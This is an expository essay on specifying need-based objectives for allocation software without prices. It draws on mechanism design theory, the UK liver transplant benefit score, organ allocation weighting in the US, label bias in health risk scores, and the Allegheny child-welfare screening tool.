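# Specifying and protecting need-based objectives for AI systems that allocate without prices

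## Allocating by need instead of by price

Need-based allocation gives out a scarce good according to people's circumstances rather than what they will pay. Councils use it to let social housing, transplant services to place donor organs, and aid agencies to distribute food and cash. In each case somebody has to decide whose circumstances count for more. Public bodies increasingly leave part of that work to software, which uses forms and records to calculate a number for each applicant.

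Need is the condition that gives a person a claim on the good under a programme's stated purpose. The allocator is the software that decides or recommends who gets the good, together with the agency that runs it. Its objective is what it should achieve, stated precisely enough to rank one allocation above another. "House the forty households in greatest need" is precise enough to do this, but "help the homeless" is too vague. Nobody can observe need directly, so the allocator relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity such as income or nights spent in a shelter. It computes a score for each applicant from its proxies and ranks or sorts people by that score.

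All of this stands in for a price.

### What a price does, and where it fails

Suppose forty flats go on the market and a hundred households want one. The rent rises until only forty households are still willing to pay it, which rations the flats without forms or caseworkers. The process also reveals something about how much households value the flats. A household that pays 900 a month when it could have walked away has shown that the flat is worth at least that much to it, and faking this would have cost it money. Economists use the term "willingness to pay" for the most a person would pay for something.

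Willingness to pay depends on both how much someone wants a good and how much it hurts them to part with money. Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, expresses willingness to pay as w = ν / (1 + r), where ν is the person's value for the good and r is their opportunity cost of money. A household that values a flat at 100 but is so short of cash that r = 1 bids 50. A comfortable household with r = 0 that values the same flat at 60 bids 60, so it gets the flat despite valuing it less.

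Whether a price or a ration better matches goods to need depends on how much people differ in need and in income. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity...*, compared a market price with the crudest form of rationing, an identical share for everyone. In his model a person buys x = A − Bλp + ε units at price p, where ε measures need, λ is what one more dollar is worth to that person (a lot to the poor, little to the rich), and A and B are constants. The ideal share is what each person would buy if all incomes were equal, and Weitzman scored both systems by their average squared distance from it. That distance is the variance of ε under equal rations, because they don't vary with need, and B²p² times the variance of λ under the market price, because purchases vary with income. Rationing therefore does better when needs are similar and incomes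 are far apart, and a higher market-clearing price strengthens the case for it. The model holds supply fixed and ignores where the sale money goes, which Weitzman warned might be the most relevant consideration of all.

Condorelli asked more generally which of all possible allocation rules is best. An agency has a number of identical objects and wants to give them to people who have some trait it values, such as the chance that a treatment saves their life. It cannot fully observe the trait, but it can observe some facts about each person and learn their willingness to pay by charging. The best rule depends on whether the expected value of serving a person rises or falls with what that person would pay. If it rises, the agency should sell the objects, even if it cares nothing for money. If it falls, selling would give them to the wrong people.

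In that second case the agency would like to favour the lowest bidders, but no rule can do this. Any better chance that tempts a person with low willingness to pay will tempt a person with high willingness to pay at least as much, so the rich would pose as poor. The agency does best to ignore willingness to pay, rank people on facts it can observe, and hold a lottery among those who look alike. It must also ban resale, or people with money will buy the objects. Condorelli's example is influenza vaccine. People in low-paid jobs would bid less for it, but they probably meet more people in a working day, so vaccinating them protects more others.

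The result also weakens some common defences of free allocation. An agency cannot justify giving a good away merely by saying that it has an aim other than profit or economic welfare. If the patients who would gain most from a treatment were also those who would pay most, selling it would serve the medical aim.

Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, added two features of real programmes, visible labels (such as an income below some threshold) and the option of handing out cash. They give each person a welfare weight, the social value of putting one more unit of money in that person's hands. Within a labelled group, the best policy is free or rationed provision for the people with the lowest willingness to pay if two conditions hold. A unit of money must be worth more in the hands of the group's average member than in the agency's next-best use,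 and everybody in the group must want the good at least somewhat, as they do with housing or basic health care. In one worked example, willingness to pay is spread evenly from 1 to 2 and does not indicate who in the group is poorer. In that case, giving everything away by lottery is best once a dollar in the group's hands is worth at least a third more than a dollar of revenue.

The first condition has a large caveat. If the agency could pay cash to everyone with the label, it would usually do better to sell at least the best units and share out the proceeds, and giving everything away to everyone would never be optimal. Giving away some of the goods can still be optimal, because a low bid for something essential is itself a sign of poverty, but in Akbarpour and colleagues' example the free share is never more than about a fifth. They are also sceptical of free housing for very broad groups.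 Where as many as a third of households qualify for help, they recommend offering the most basic homes by lottery at a low price and charging progressively higher rents for better ones.

The case against prices is strong when the eligible group is poor, everyone in it wants the good, the neediest can pay least, and cash is not on offer for administrative or political reasons. Housing for families in crisis meets these conditions fairly well, but subsidised housing for a third of a country does not. When the good is itself money, charging for it is rarely a useful way to get information from people, as Li and Qiu (2026) observe in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*.

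### What goes missing with the price

*Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* (Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, 2019) notes that without payments, people tend to claim the highest value possible, since a strong claim costs them nothing. A planner who allocates a single item once can then do no better than give it to whoever has the highest *expected* value, estimated before anyone makes a claim. Repeated allocation helps because the planner can make a large claim today count against that person later. This suits colleagues sharing a meeting room but is little help to a family that will apply for a home only once.

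Asking more detailed questions does not solve this problem. Akbarpour and colleagues consider a housing agency that wants to favour people with poor income prospects. Applicants know more about their own prospects than any official does, but if the agency offers better terms to those who report poor prospects, everyone has a reason to report them.

An agency can learn a little about need by letting people choose between different goods. Tokarski (2026), in *Targeting Without Transfers*, separates absolute need (how badly someone wants any flat at all) from relative preference (how much they prefer one flat to another). Choices directly reveal only relative preference. Two applicants who both like the north side twice as much as the south will pick the same option from any menu, even if one is sleeping rough and the other merely wants a change. The agency can therefore learn about absolute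 need only if it is correlated with relative preference. This may be true in housing, where Tokarski cites evidence that lower-income applicants are less choosy about which unit they get, but such a correlation is a weak basis for a housing policy.

Mechanism design is the study of such problems. The Nobel Prize page *Mechanism design theory* describes it as the search for the best rules of the game for reaching a given objective. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism as a game in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. By this definition, a housing form and the formula that ranks the answers together make up a mechanism. Applicants' private information is what they know about themselves that the agency does not. Their incentives are what they stand to gain by giving one answer rather than another. A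 companion page, *Popular information*, gives the everyday example of well-insured workers who say they are sick to get out of work.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest answers serve each person's own interest. The strictest version of this is strategyproofness, under which nobody can gain by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes the condition as

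u_i(F(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_i) ≥ u_i(F(θ′_i, θ_−i), θ_i)

for every person i, every true situation θ_i, every false report θ′_i and every set of reports θ_−i from everyone else. F is the rule that turns reports into an allocation, and u_i is how good the result is for person i. The left side is what an honest applicant gets. The right side is what the same applicant, in the same real situation, gets by lying. A weaker version asks only that honesty pay on average, given what people expect the others to report.

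A plain lottery among all applicants is strategyproof, meaning no one can gain by lying, because it ignores what they write. Giving the flats to whoever claims the greatest need is not strategyproof, because applicants can gain by exaggerating. Some rules use what applicants report and are still strategyproof, but each sacrifices some other desirable property.

The revelation principle, a theorem from mechanism design, explains why better questionnaires have limits. If a complicated procedure produces an outcome once people have learned how to respond to it strategically, a simpler rule could produce the same outcome by asking for the truth and then applying each person's strategy for them. So if no rule that gives people reason to answer truthfully can reach an allocation, no interview technique or form can reach it either, unless it adds something new, such as a record the applicant did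 not write or a penalty for lying.

### One hundred households and forty flats

In a hypothetical town, 100 households apply for 40 flats. Their true need scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If everyone is honest, the town sets a cut-off at 60 and houses the 40 households above it, whose average need is 80.

Suppose that need falls steadily as income rises, and that the town auctions the flats. The 40 richest households win, with needs between 0 and 40 and an average of 20. A lottery among all 100 households gives an average of 50. From worst to best, the methods are auction, lottery and honest ranking, as we would expect from Condorelli's result when the neediest can pay least.

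But the ranking's entire 30-point advantage over a lottery depends on households answering truthfully. If every household writes 100 on the form, all hundred tie, and the town has to draw lots and is back at 50.

Even a few false claims can do damage. If ten households with needs spread evenly below the cut-off claim 100 and everyone else is honest, the ten get flats and the remaining 30 flats go to the households with needs above 70. The average need of the households housed drops from 80 to about 71. Ten households with needs between 60 and 70 now go without. These are exclusion errors, in which the programme leaves out someone in need. The ten flats that went to households below 60 are inclusion errors, in which the programme serves someone who is not in need by its own standard.

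Even a little verified information helps a lot here. Suppose the town has a reliable record that shows only whether each household's need is above or below 50. It can discard the forms, hold a lottery among the 50 households in the upper half, and reach an average of 75, which recovers 25 of the 30 points. But the record may not stay reliable, because households that know what it is for may find ways to change it.

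### Misreporting, gaming and value drift

Misreporting is giving false information about one's need or preferences to get a better allocation. In the town, a household with a true need of 40 falsely writes that it has been sleeping in a car and receives a score of 85. Li and Qiu cite a 2005 US Government Accountability Office finding that real applicants for public housing under-reported their income and hid assets.

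Gaming is spending effort or money to change a score without changing the need it is meant to measure. For example, a household with a true need of 55 pays an adviser to describe its real back trouble in the words that earn points, and scores 62. Li and Qiu treat lying and gaming in one model, where each point of inflation above the truth costs the applicant a fixed amount η, so this household would pay 5η to reach the cut-off of 60. Whether the flat is worth that, and how the town should set its scores in response, is a separate design problem. In practice, lying and gaming are better treated separately, because an audit, a costly check on whether a claim is true, can expose a lie but will find nothing false in the household's account of its back trouble.

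Value drift is a change, which nobody openly decided on, in the objective a system serves in practice. For example, two years after launch, housing staff whose managers judge them on how fast flats fill might have started passing over households that need an adapted bathroom. No applicant would have lied or spent any money, and the written objective would not have changed.

Goodhart's law underlies much of this. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy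 and Goodhart (2023) analyse a version close to the town's situation. An analyst fits a prediction model to clean data, and the people it is later applied to then alter their inputs at a cost. If that cost grows with the square of the change, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the model's squared slopes, so a formula that puts large weights on a few answers is open to more distortion than one that spreads small weights over many. A score that tracked need closely in a pilot survey, when no flat depended on it, may therefore track need much less well once it is used to allocate flats.

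Goodhart's law is a tendency, and how much harm it does depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) built an example in which optimizing the measure too hard ends up hurting the goal. The gap in their example is heavy-tailed, meaning that it is occasionally enormous. Ranking households by score puts such cases at the top of the list when the error makes a household's score far too high.

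An agency that builds such a system faces these problems in roughly this order. It has to define need, then choose what the software will predict and which evidence it will accept. Next, it has to set the allocation rule, design a scoring formula that is not worth gaming, and back it up with audits, penalties and fraud investigations. Applicants also need a way to contest the result, and caseworkers need a way to override it, especially if a language model assesses need. Once the flats are filling, someone has to keep checking that the system still serves the town's original aim.

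## Deciding what counts as need

The hundred households in the earlier example had true need scores from 0 to 100. A real council has to decide what such a score measures before it can score anyone, and sensible people will disagree about that. In an invented case, four households apply for a single flat. The council has chosen to judge results by how many of the next 24 months a household spends in stable housing.

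| Household | Condition now (0 is worst) | Months on the list | Months housed without the flat | Months housed with the flat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill woman sleeping rough | 10 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Family facing eviction next month | 60 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| Young man moving between friends' sofas | 35 | 8 | 9 | 23 | 14 |
| Couple in an overcrowded flat | 50 | 40 | 18 | 24 | 6 |

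The woman gains little because she needs nursing care that the flat doesn't come with, and the family's debts would put any tenancy at risk. Write w_i for household i's condition today, Y_i(0) for the outcome the council expects if the household does not get the flat, Y_i(1) for the outcome if it does, and t_i for its time on the list. Four common definitions of need then give four different answers:

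- Priority to the worst off means the lowest w_i, so the woman sleeping rough gets the flat.
- Urgency means the lowest Y_i(0), which favours the family.
- Benefit means the largest Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), which favours the young man.
- Waiting time means the largest t_i, which favours the couple.

Better data would sharpen the numbers in the table, but it wouldn't tell the council which column to use.

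### The case for each definition

Institutions were deciding what counts as need long before they had software. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) draws on the work of Jon Elster, whose 1992 book *Local Justice* examined how bodies such as transplant committees and draft boards share out scarce goods and burdens. The justice is local because each institution chooses principles for the good it allocates, and principles that suit kidneys may not suit school places. Elster's long list of principles includes queues, lotteries, quotas, age, sex and influence. A series of decisions that each look fair locally can still disadvantage one group overall.

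Das picks out three ways of choosing whom to serve that depend on a person's welfare, which he simplifies to a single number w. An institution can serve those with the lowest w beforehand, as most US homelessness services try to do. It can serve those who will have the highest w afterwards, as a selective school does when it admits children who would have done well anywhere. Or it can serve those whose w will rise most, as battlefield medics do when they pass over both the lightly wounded and the dying. The first covers both the worst off and the most urgent, but these differ when someone's situation is about to change. The family in the table, for example, is comfortable today but will be in serious trouble in a month.

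Das's main argument for serving the sickest or poorest first is that people find it harmful to live in a society that might give up on them. Organ programmes commonly put the sickest first for this reason, even where transplanting healthier patients earlier would give better results overall. The argument for ranking people by benefit is that it puts each flat or organ where it does most good. Das cites work with two colleagues on the "price of fairness", the total welfare a programme loses by following a fairness rule instead of maximising the total. The loss was often smaller when they ranked people by benefit than when they put the most vulnerable first.

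The definitions also differ in how much an agency must know to apply them. Giving priority to the worst off requires only an assessment of the present, while judging urgency requires a forecast. Judging benefit requires two forecasts for each person, one with the flat and one without it, and the agency can check at most one of them because only one of those outcomes can happen.

Allocating by waiting time requires no forecast and treats every claim as equal, which makes it attractive where officials don't trust their own judgement or applicants don't trust the officials. It works badly for people who cannot wait. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, looked at US heart patients in the highest urgency class between 2010 and 2024. Of those who died on the list, nearly 14% died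 within a week of joining it, too soon to have gained any priority by waiting. A queue also gives hospitals a reason to list patients early.

### The UK liver score

Most countries rank liver patients by urgency, usually with the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD). *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes MELD as a basic algorithm for predicting survival on the waiting list. The United States still uses it, and a 2026 notice from the federal health resources agency (HRSA), *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25*, gives recent reference values. Britain has its own version, UKELD, which relies on blood levels of a few markers. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that UKELD predicted the survival of British patients better than MELD did. A patient normally needs a UKELD of at least 49 to join the British waiting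 list, and a score above 60 indicates very urgent disease.

Until 2018 the UK offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to estimated need. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, asked a working group to find a system that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group recommended ranking patients by benefit (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, 2025). The resulting Transplant Benefit Score came into use in March 2018.

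The score combines two statistical models. One, called M1, predicts how long a patient would survive on the list without a transplant. The other, M2, predicts how long the same patient would survive after receiving the particular liver on offer. Both stop counting at five years. If T₀ is survival without a transplant and T₁ is survival with this liver, then

TBS = E[min(T₁, 5 years)] − E[min(T₀, 5 years)]

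where E stands for the expected value. A patient who would live another thirty years after the operation therefore counts as living five. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood results and tumour size, and six about the donor, so everyone's score changes with each liver. The hospital treating the highest scorer gets the first offer.

Benefit is only part of the British policy. "Super-urgent" patients, whose livers have suddenly failed, come first, in order of registration time. When a liver reaches the ordinary adult list, a random draw by the software gives it a 10% chance of going to patients with less common conditions, whom the policy ranks by waiting time. The 10% reflects their share of registrations. The score isn't used for livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, which make up about half the total according to the British Liver Trust, a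 patient charity. Doctors at the nearest centre decide who gets those. The policy for this one organ therefore uses benefit, a queue, a lottery and clinical discretion, much as Elster's catalogue would lead one to expect.

The main evidence for the score comes from Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They simulated three rules on registrations not used to build the models: ranking by M1 alone, by M2 alone, and by the difference. Ranking by the difference gave the best results for deaths and life-years. After the launch, deaths on the waiting list fell, survival from the time of listing rose, and survival after transplant did not get worse. These are the results the working group had asked for. But the before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret than the simulation, because the score was introduced at the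 same time as a switch from regional lists to a national one, which could have saved lives under almost any sensible ranking.

### Five years or a lifetime

In 2024 researchers tested how the score treats age, using records of patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed over two decades. Older and younger patients were equally ill, with a median UKELD of 56 in both groups. Their predicted survival looked like this:

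| Age group | Days without a transplant | Days with a transplant | Benefit in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,336 |
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 712 |

The benefits here are differences between medians. The researchers instead calculated a score for each patient, and the medians of those scores were 1,317 and 706. Older patients could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

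Of the 624-day gap in benefit, 598 days come from the prediction of survival without a transplant and only 26 from the prediction with one. Predicted survival is capped at five years (1,826 days), and both groups are near that cap with a transplant, so the second prediction can differ little between them. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that a score presented as a measure of benefit mostly measures urgency. They trace part of this argument to an exchange of letters in the *Lancet* that included *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe, 2023).

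A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that capping the count at five years understates what a young adult gains. The developers had chosen five years because they had data for that period but not for longer ones.

To see how much the cap matters, suppose a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 with one, while a 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without one and 35 with one.

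| Horizon | Benefit to the 65-year-old | Benefit to the 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 20 years | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| No limit | 11.3 | 32.6 |

Doubling the horizon to ten years does not change the order. As long as both patients would outlive the horizon with help, the older one leads by 1.7 years, the difference in how soon they would die without it. The ranking flips only when the horizon passes 13.7 years. A health service that wanted to rank patients by lifetime benefit would have to forecast survival well beyond that, for patients whose treatment will probably change in the meantime. A modest extension of the horizon would leave young patients ranked about where they are now.

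The lifetime figures don't justify giving the liver to the 30-year-old either, because they compare having this liver with never having one, and the 30-year-old can wait. If another suitable liver becomes available in a year, giving this one to the 65-year-old saves both, for a total of roughly 47 years of life. If the 30-year-old gets this one, the 65-year-old dies waiting and the total is under 36. I think this is the best argument for a score dominated by urgency, but it depends on the second liver arriving.

 

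That condition is often not met, because sicker patients keep joining the list above the person who can wait. According to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, which summarises a BBC report, younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than those over 60.

The score put younger patients at a disadvantage but did not shut them out, so some criticism of it went too far. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. Narayanan and colleagues printed a reply from NHS Blood and Transplant, which said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three financial years, and another 285 by other routes.

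The agency has adjusted the score several times. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*, it re-estimated the models in October 2022, after complaints that cancer patients were getting very few offers, and in May 2023 it removed a factor for being in hospital. A full review followed in 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile-duct disease that often strikes in early adulthood, says in its response, *NLOS*, that the review's draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with some account of quality of life, and said that age should not enter as an unadjusted variable. The agency's medical director announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, would help lead its implementation.

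The review has not yet changed how the scheme defines need. The agency's October 2025 policy still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in 2026, describes the scheme the same way.

### Who sets the weights

In a similar recent dispute in Britain, the rules for allocating hearts from donors aged 16 or over placed children behind adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children waited five times longer, and that after pressure from doctors and families, the NHS transplant agency announced in December 2026 that it would give them much higher priority. The agency changed how much weight it gave children's claims, although there was no new medical finding about them.

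The United States has tried to make such choices openly, beginning with lungs. Its national transplant network, the OPTN, replaced rigid priority classes with "continuous distribution", which gives each patient a composite score

S_i = a₁x_i1 + a₂x_i2 + … + a_Kx_iK

where each x is the patient's rating on one attribute, such as urgency or expected survival after transplant, and each a is the weight of that attribute. Under the old kind of system, a trivial difference could move a patient across a class boundary and past hundreds of others. A weighted sum removes those cliffs. It also puts the value judgements in plain view, which a post on a BMJ blog counts as one of the benefits of using algorithms at all.

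To choose the weights, the OPTN consulted its community, which includes surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare attributes two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. Suppose a participant rates urgency twice as important as survival after transplant, and survival three times as important as a short journey for the organ. Those answers imply a ratio of 6 to 3 to 1, or weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best, and the organisers then combine the results across participants.

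Anagnostides and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, object to this on several grounds. One is that people have a stake in the answers. A small rural hospital gains when organs travel further and a big urban one loses, so their staff are unlikely to give impartial views on distance. Patients have reason to overstate the importance of whatever attributes they have. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic voting result, implies that essentially no reasonable voting rule can prevent such strategic answers. The team bases this part of its case on incentives and theory, and does not measure how far the answers on lungs were skewed.

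Their practical objections are more damaging. The number of pairs grows quickly, so ten attributes require 45 comparisons. Each comparison also asks people to hold everything else equal, although the attributes tend to be correlated in real patients. Very urgent patients, for example, often have poorer prospects after surgery.

The critique's most fundamental point is that a weight on an attribute is only a means to an end, and few people can say what a weight of 0.15 will do to a waiting list over ten years. In a tentative survey for the planned heart system, having previously donated an organ received a weight of 13.9%. The right weight is arguably zero if the aim is to get the most from a fixed pool of patients and hearts, but a positive weight could save lives if rewarding donors encourages more people to donate. Survey participants cannot be expected to work out which effect is larger.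 Anagnostides and colleagues would ask the public what results it wants and use a computer to find the weights that produce them.

Asking people about ends is a good idea, but the liver score shows how it can fail. The working group stated its ends clearly and left the means to statisticians, and the five-year cap was added as a technical detail. The approach works only if people also see whom the finished formula would affect, and how, before they approve it. A simulation that reported waiting times by age group would have shown the problem even to people who had never heard of a survival model.

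Public participation has risks too. Das recalls the Seattle committee that chose patients for scarce dialysis machines in the 1960s and relied heavily on their social worth and economic status. Surveying a community with similar prejudices would build those prejudices into the weights in an AI system's objective.

### What a written objective must contain

Here is an objective that the town could give to its software:

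*Among households that have no secure home or will lose theirs within two months, choose the forty for which a flat adds the most months of stable housing over the next 24 months. Count each added month one and a half times for households with children. Do not count nationality, or anyone's opinion of whether a household deserves help.*

The need-based objective specifies a population, an outcome, a time horizon, weights, and factors that must not count. Each of these can change who gets a flat. The population rule excludes the overcrowded couple, despite their 40 months on the list. The weight for children raises the family's 12 added months to 18, which puts the family ahead of the young man, who has 14.

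The entry rule and the ranking also have to be consistent with each other. They weren't in the Scottish results, where some older patients scored well enough for an offer but were too healthy to meet the ordinary standard for joining the list.

Choosing one outcome means leaving out others. The liver score measures days alive but not what those days are like, which matters to PSC Support's members, some of whom describe their time on the list as "years lost". The draft review agreed that the risk of death does not capture all of need, but it also found a lack of validated tools for measuring these patients' quality of life. An agency in that position should write down both the outcome it would like to use and the one it can measure, because [predictions trained on the wrong outcome] tend to go unnoticed where the two differ.

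The horizon needs a stated reason, and "we had five years of data" is a reason to keep looking for more.

Exclusions are the hardest part to write well. Narayanan and colleagues warn that removing a sensitive fact such as age from a model's inputs is usually ineffective, because other facts act as proxies for it. A ban on counting age therefore has to specify whether it forbids using age as an input or forbids one age group waiting far longer than another. These two rules can conflict. Removing age from the liver models could make them worse at identifying older patients who are about to die, while evening out the waits might require the software to use age.

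## Choosing what the system predicts

An agency with a written objective still has to turn it into a score, and many agencies use software to learn the score from old cases. The developers start with a file of past applicants that contains, for each one, the facts x_i the agency knew at the time and an outcome Y_i recorded later, called the label. The software searches for the formula f that minimizes the average of (Y_i − f(x_i))². With enough cases, f(x) comes close to the average outcome among people whose records look like x.

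The label determines the system's actual objective, even if the agency wrote down a different one. The town's objective was months of stable housing. If its database records only whether a household applied for help again, a score trained on that database ranks households by their chance of reapplying, and a family that gives up on the council and moves into a car counts as a success.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

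Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give extra attention to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so health systems use software to help choose patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) notes that such software often predicts a patient's future medical spending as a proxy for medical need.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested one widely used product of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, as measured by signs of uncontrolled illness. Spending had looked like a good proxy for need by some measures of accuracy, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because Black patients had less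 access to care.

Better software would not have helped, because even a perfect forecast of spending can rank a healthier patient ahead of a sicker one. In a hypothetical example, a Black patient has an illness of severity 8 and gets 60% of the care she needs, which costs 4.8 units. A White patient has an illness of severity 5 and gets all the care he needs, which costs 5 units. The forecast ranks him ahead of her, although she is sicker.

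Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing the gap would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, the bias fell by 84% when the researchers changed the label so that the algorithm no longer predicted future cost alone. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that they studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. The same problem could arise wherever a record measures what people received instead of what they needed.

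### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a learned score on calls to its child-welfare hotline since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect. For other calls, screeners decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) gives screeners this score, which ranges from 1 to 20.

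The first version of the tool combined two predictions: whether a court would remove the child from home within two years, and whether someone would call about the child again. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain why they dropped the second. A child could score high on it merely because a custody dispute was producing frequent calls. Racial disparities were also larger in initial calls than at any other step in the process, so predicting further calls over-represented Black children. And when the team compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the prediction of repeat calls added nothing to the prediction of removal.

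For the second version, the developers started with 451 facts about the child, the family, the allegation and the alleged perpetrator, drawn from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records. LASSO, a statistical method that discards weak predictors, kept 126 of them. When a child whom a court later removed is compared with one whom it did not, the removed child has the higher score about 76% of the time. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% of predicted risk, and around 55% of the calls in which a child scored 20 ended in a removal within two years.

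Removal is more serious than a repeat call, but it is still partly the agency's decision. Officials can take a child into care only after somebody has called, a screener has sent an investigator, and a judge has agreed. Two children in equal danger will have different chances of removal if officials watch one family more closely. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the concern that models like theirs may predict "institutionalized or system response" instead of the underlying danger. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that, as a safeguard, investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot sway their view of the family. But the score still influences which families they visit, and therefore which removals later versions of the model can learn from.

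Using public services can also raise a family's score. The first version used records of welfare payments and food assistance. The developers left these out of the second version because the data had changed over time, not on principle. But the second version added birth records, including a variable for whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had paid for the child's birth. The behavioural-health records also come from public agencies, so a parent who pays for a private therapist probably doesn't appear in them.

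### The audit and the county's reply

The most thorough outside criticism is *The Devil is in the Details*, which the American Civil Liberties Union published with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group in 2023. Using the county's data, the auditors found pairs of people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural-health history. The score with that history was up to three points higher.

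They then retrained the model without the contested inputs. Leaving out juvenile-probation records reduced the main measure of accuracy from 0.739 to 0.737. Leaving out behavioural-health records and every "ever in" variable as well, such as whether a parent had ever been in the county jail, still lowered it by less than 0.01. Once an "ever in" variable is true of a family, it stays true permanently. These variables are also unevenly distributed by race. The "ever in jail" marker applied to 65% of calls about Black households and 40% of calls about other households.

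The auditors also objected to how the county combines scores. Screeners see one result per household, based on its highest-scoring child. In the audit's example, a caller reports neglect of a five-year-old who scores 5, but a 15-year-old sibling scores 18, so the whole family is labeled "high risk". This rule would label 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households, and differences in the number of children do not explain the gap. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) lists a second article by the same team, on the tool's "overestimation of utility and risk".

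The county did not comment before the audit came out, although the auditors asked it twice. In its 2024 summary, the county argues that the tool has narrowed racial gaps. Before the launch, Black children with high scores were 10.6 percentage points more likely than White children with high scores to face an investigation. Afterwards the difference was 1.8 points. The gap in removals among investigated families fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers produced these figures, using calls that the tool did not affect as a comparison. A journal accepted their paper in May 2026. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) had found no significant change in disparities, but it covered only the tool's first 17 months.

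Both sides can be right. The county compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it, while the auditors compared the tool with other versions of itself, so the county's figures on racial gaps don't bear on the retraining result. Screeners working alone may well have treated Black families worse, and the tool may still include inputs that burden those families for almost no gain in accuracy.

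Some of the county's other evidence is partly circular. The county reports that unaided screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismiss a quarter of the highest-risk ones, but it classifies the cases using the model's own risk estimates.

The tool was still in use in 2026. Its developers trained it to predict a child's removal from home, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

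### What screeners know that the score leaves out

Screeners often disagree with the score, and a software fault showed that they are often right to. While the first version was in use, some inputs reached the model incorrectly, so screeners saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, and for 15% in the second. The screeners could still look up the original records and listen to the caller, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. That last advantage may fade, since *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners follow the score more closely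 than those who had made decisions without it.

They also took the tool into account. Among calls that the correct score would have marked for mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after.

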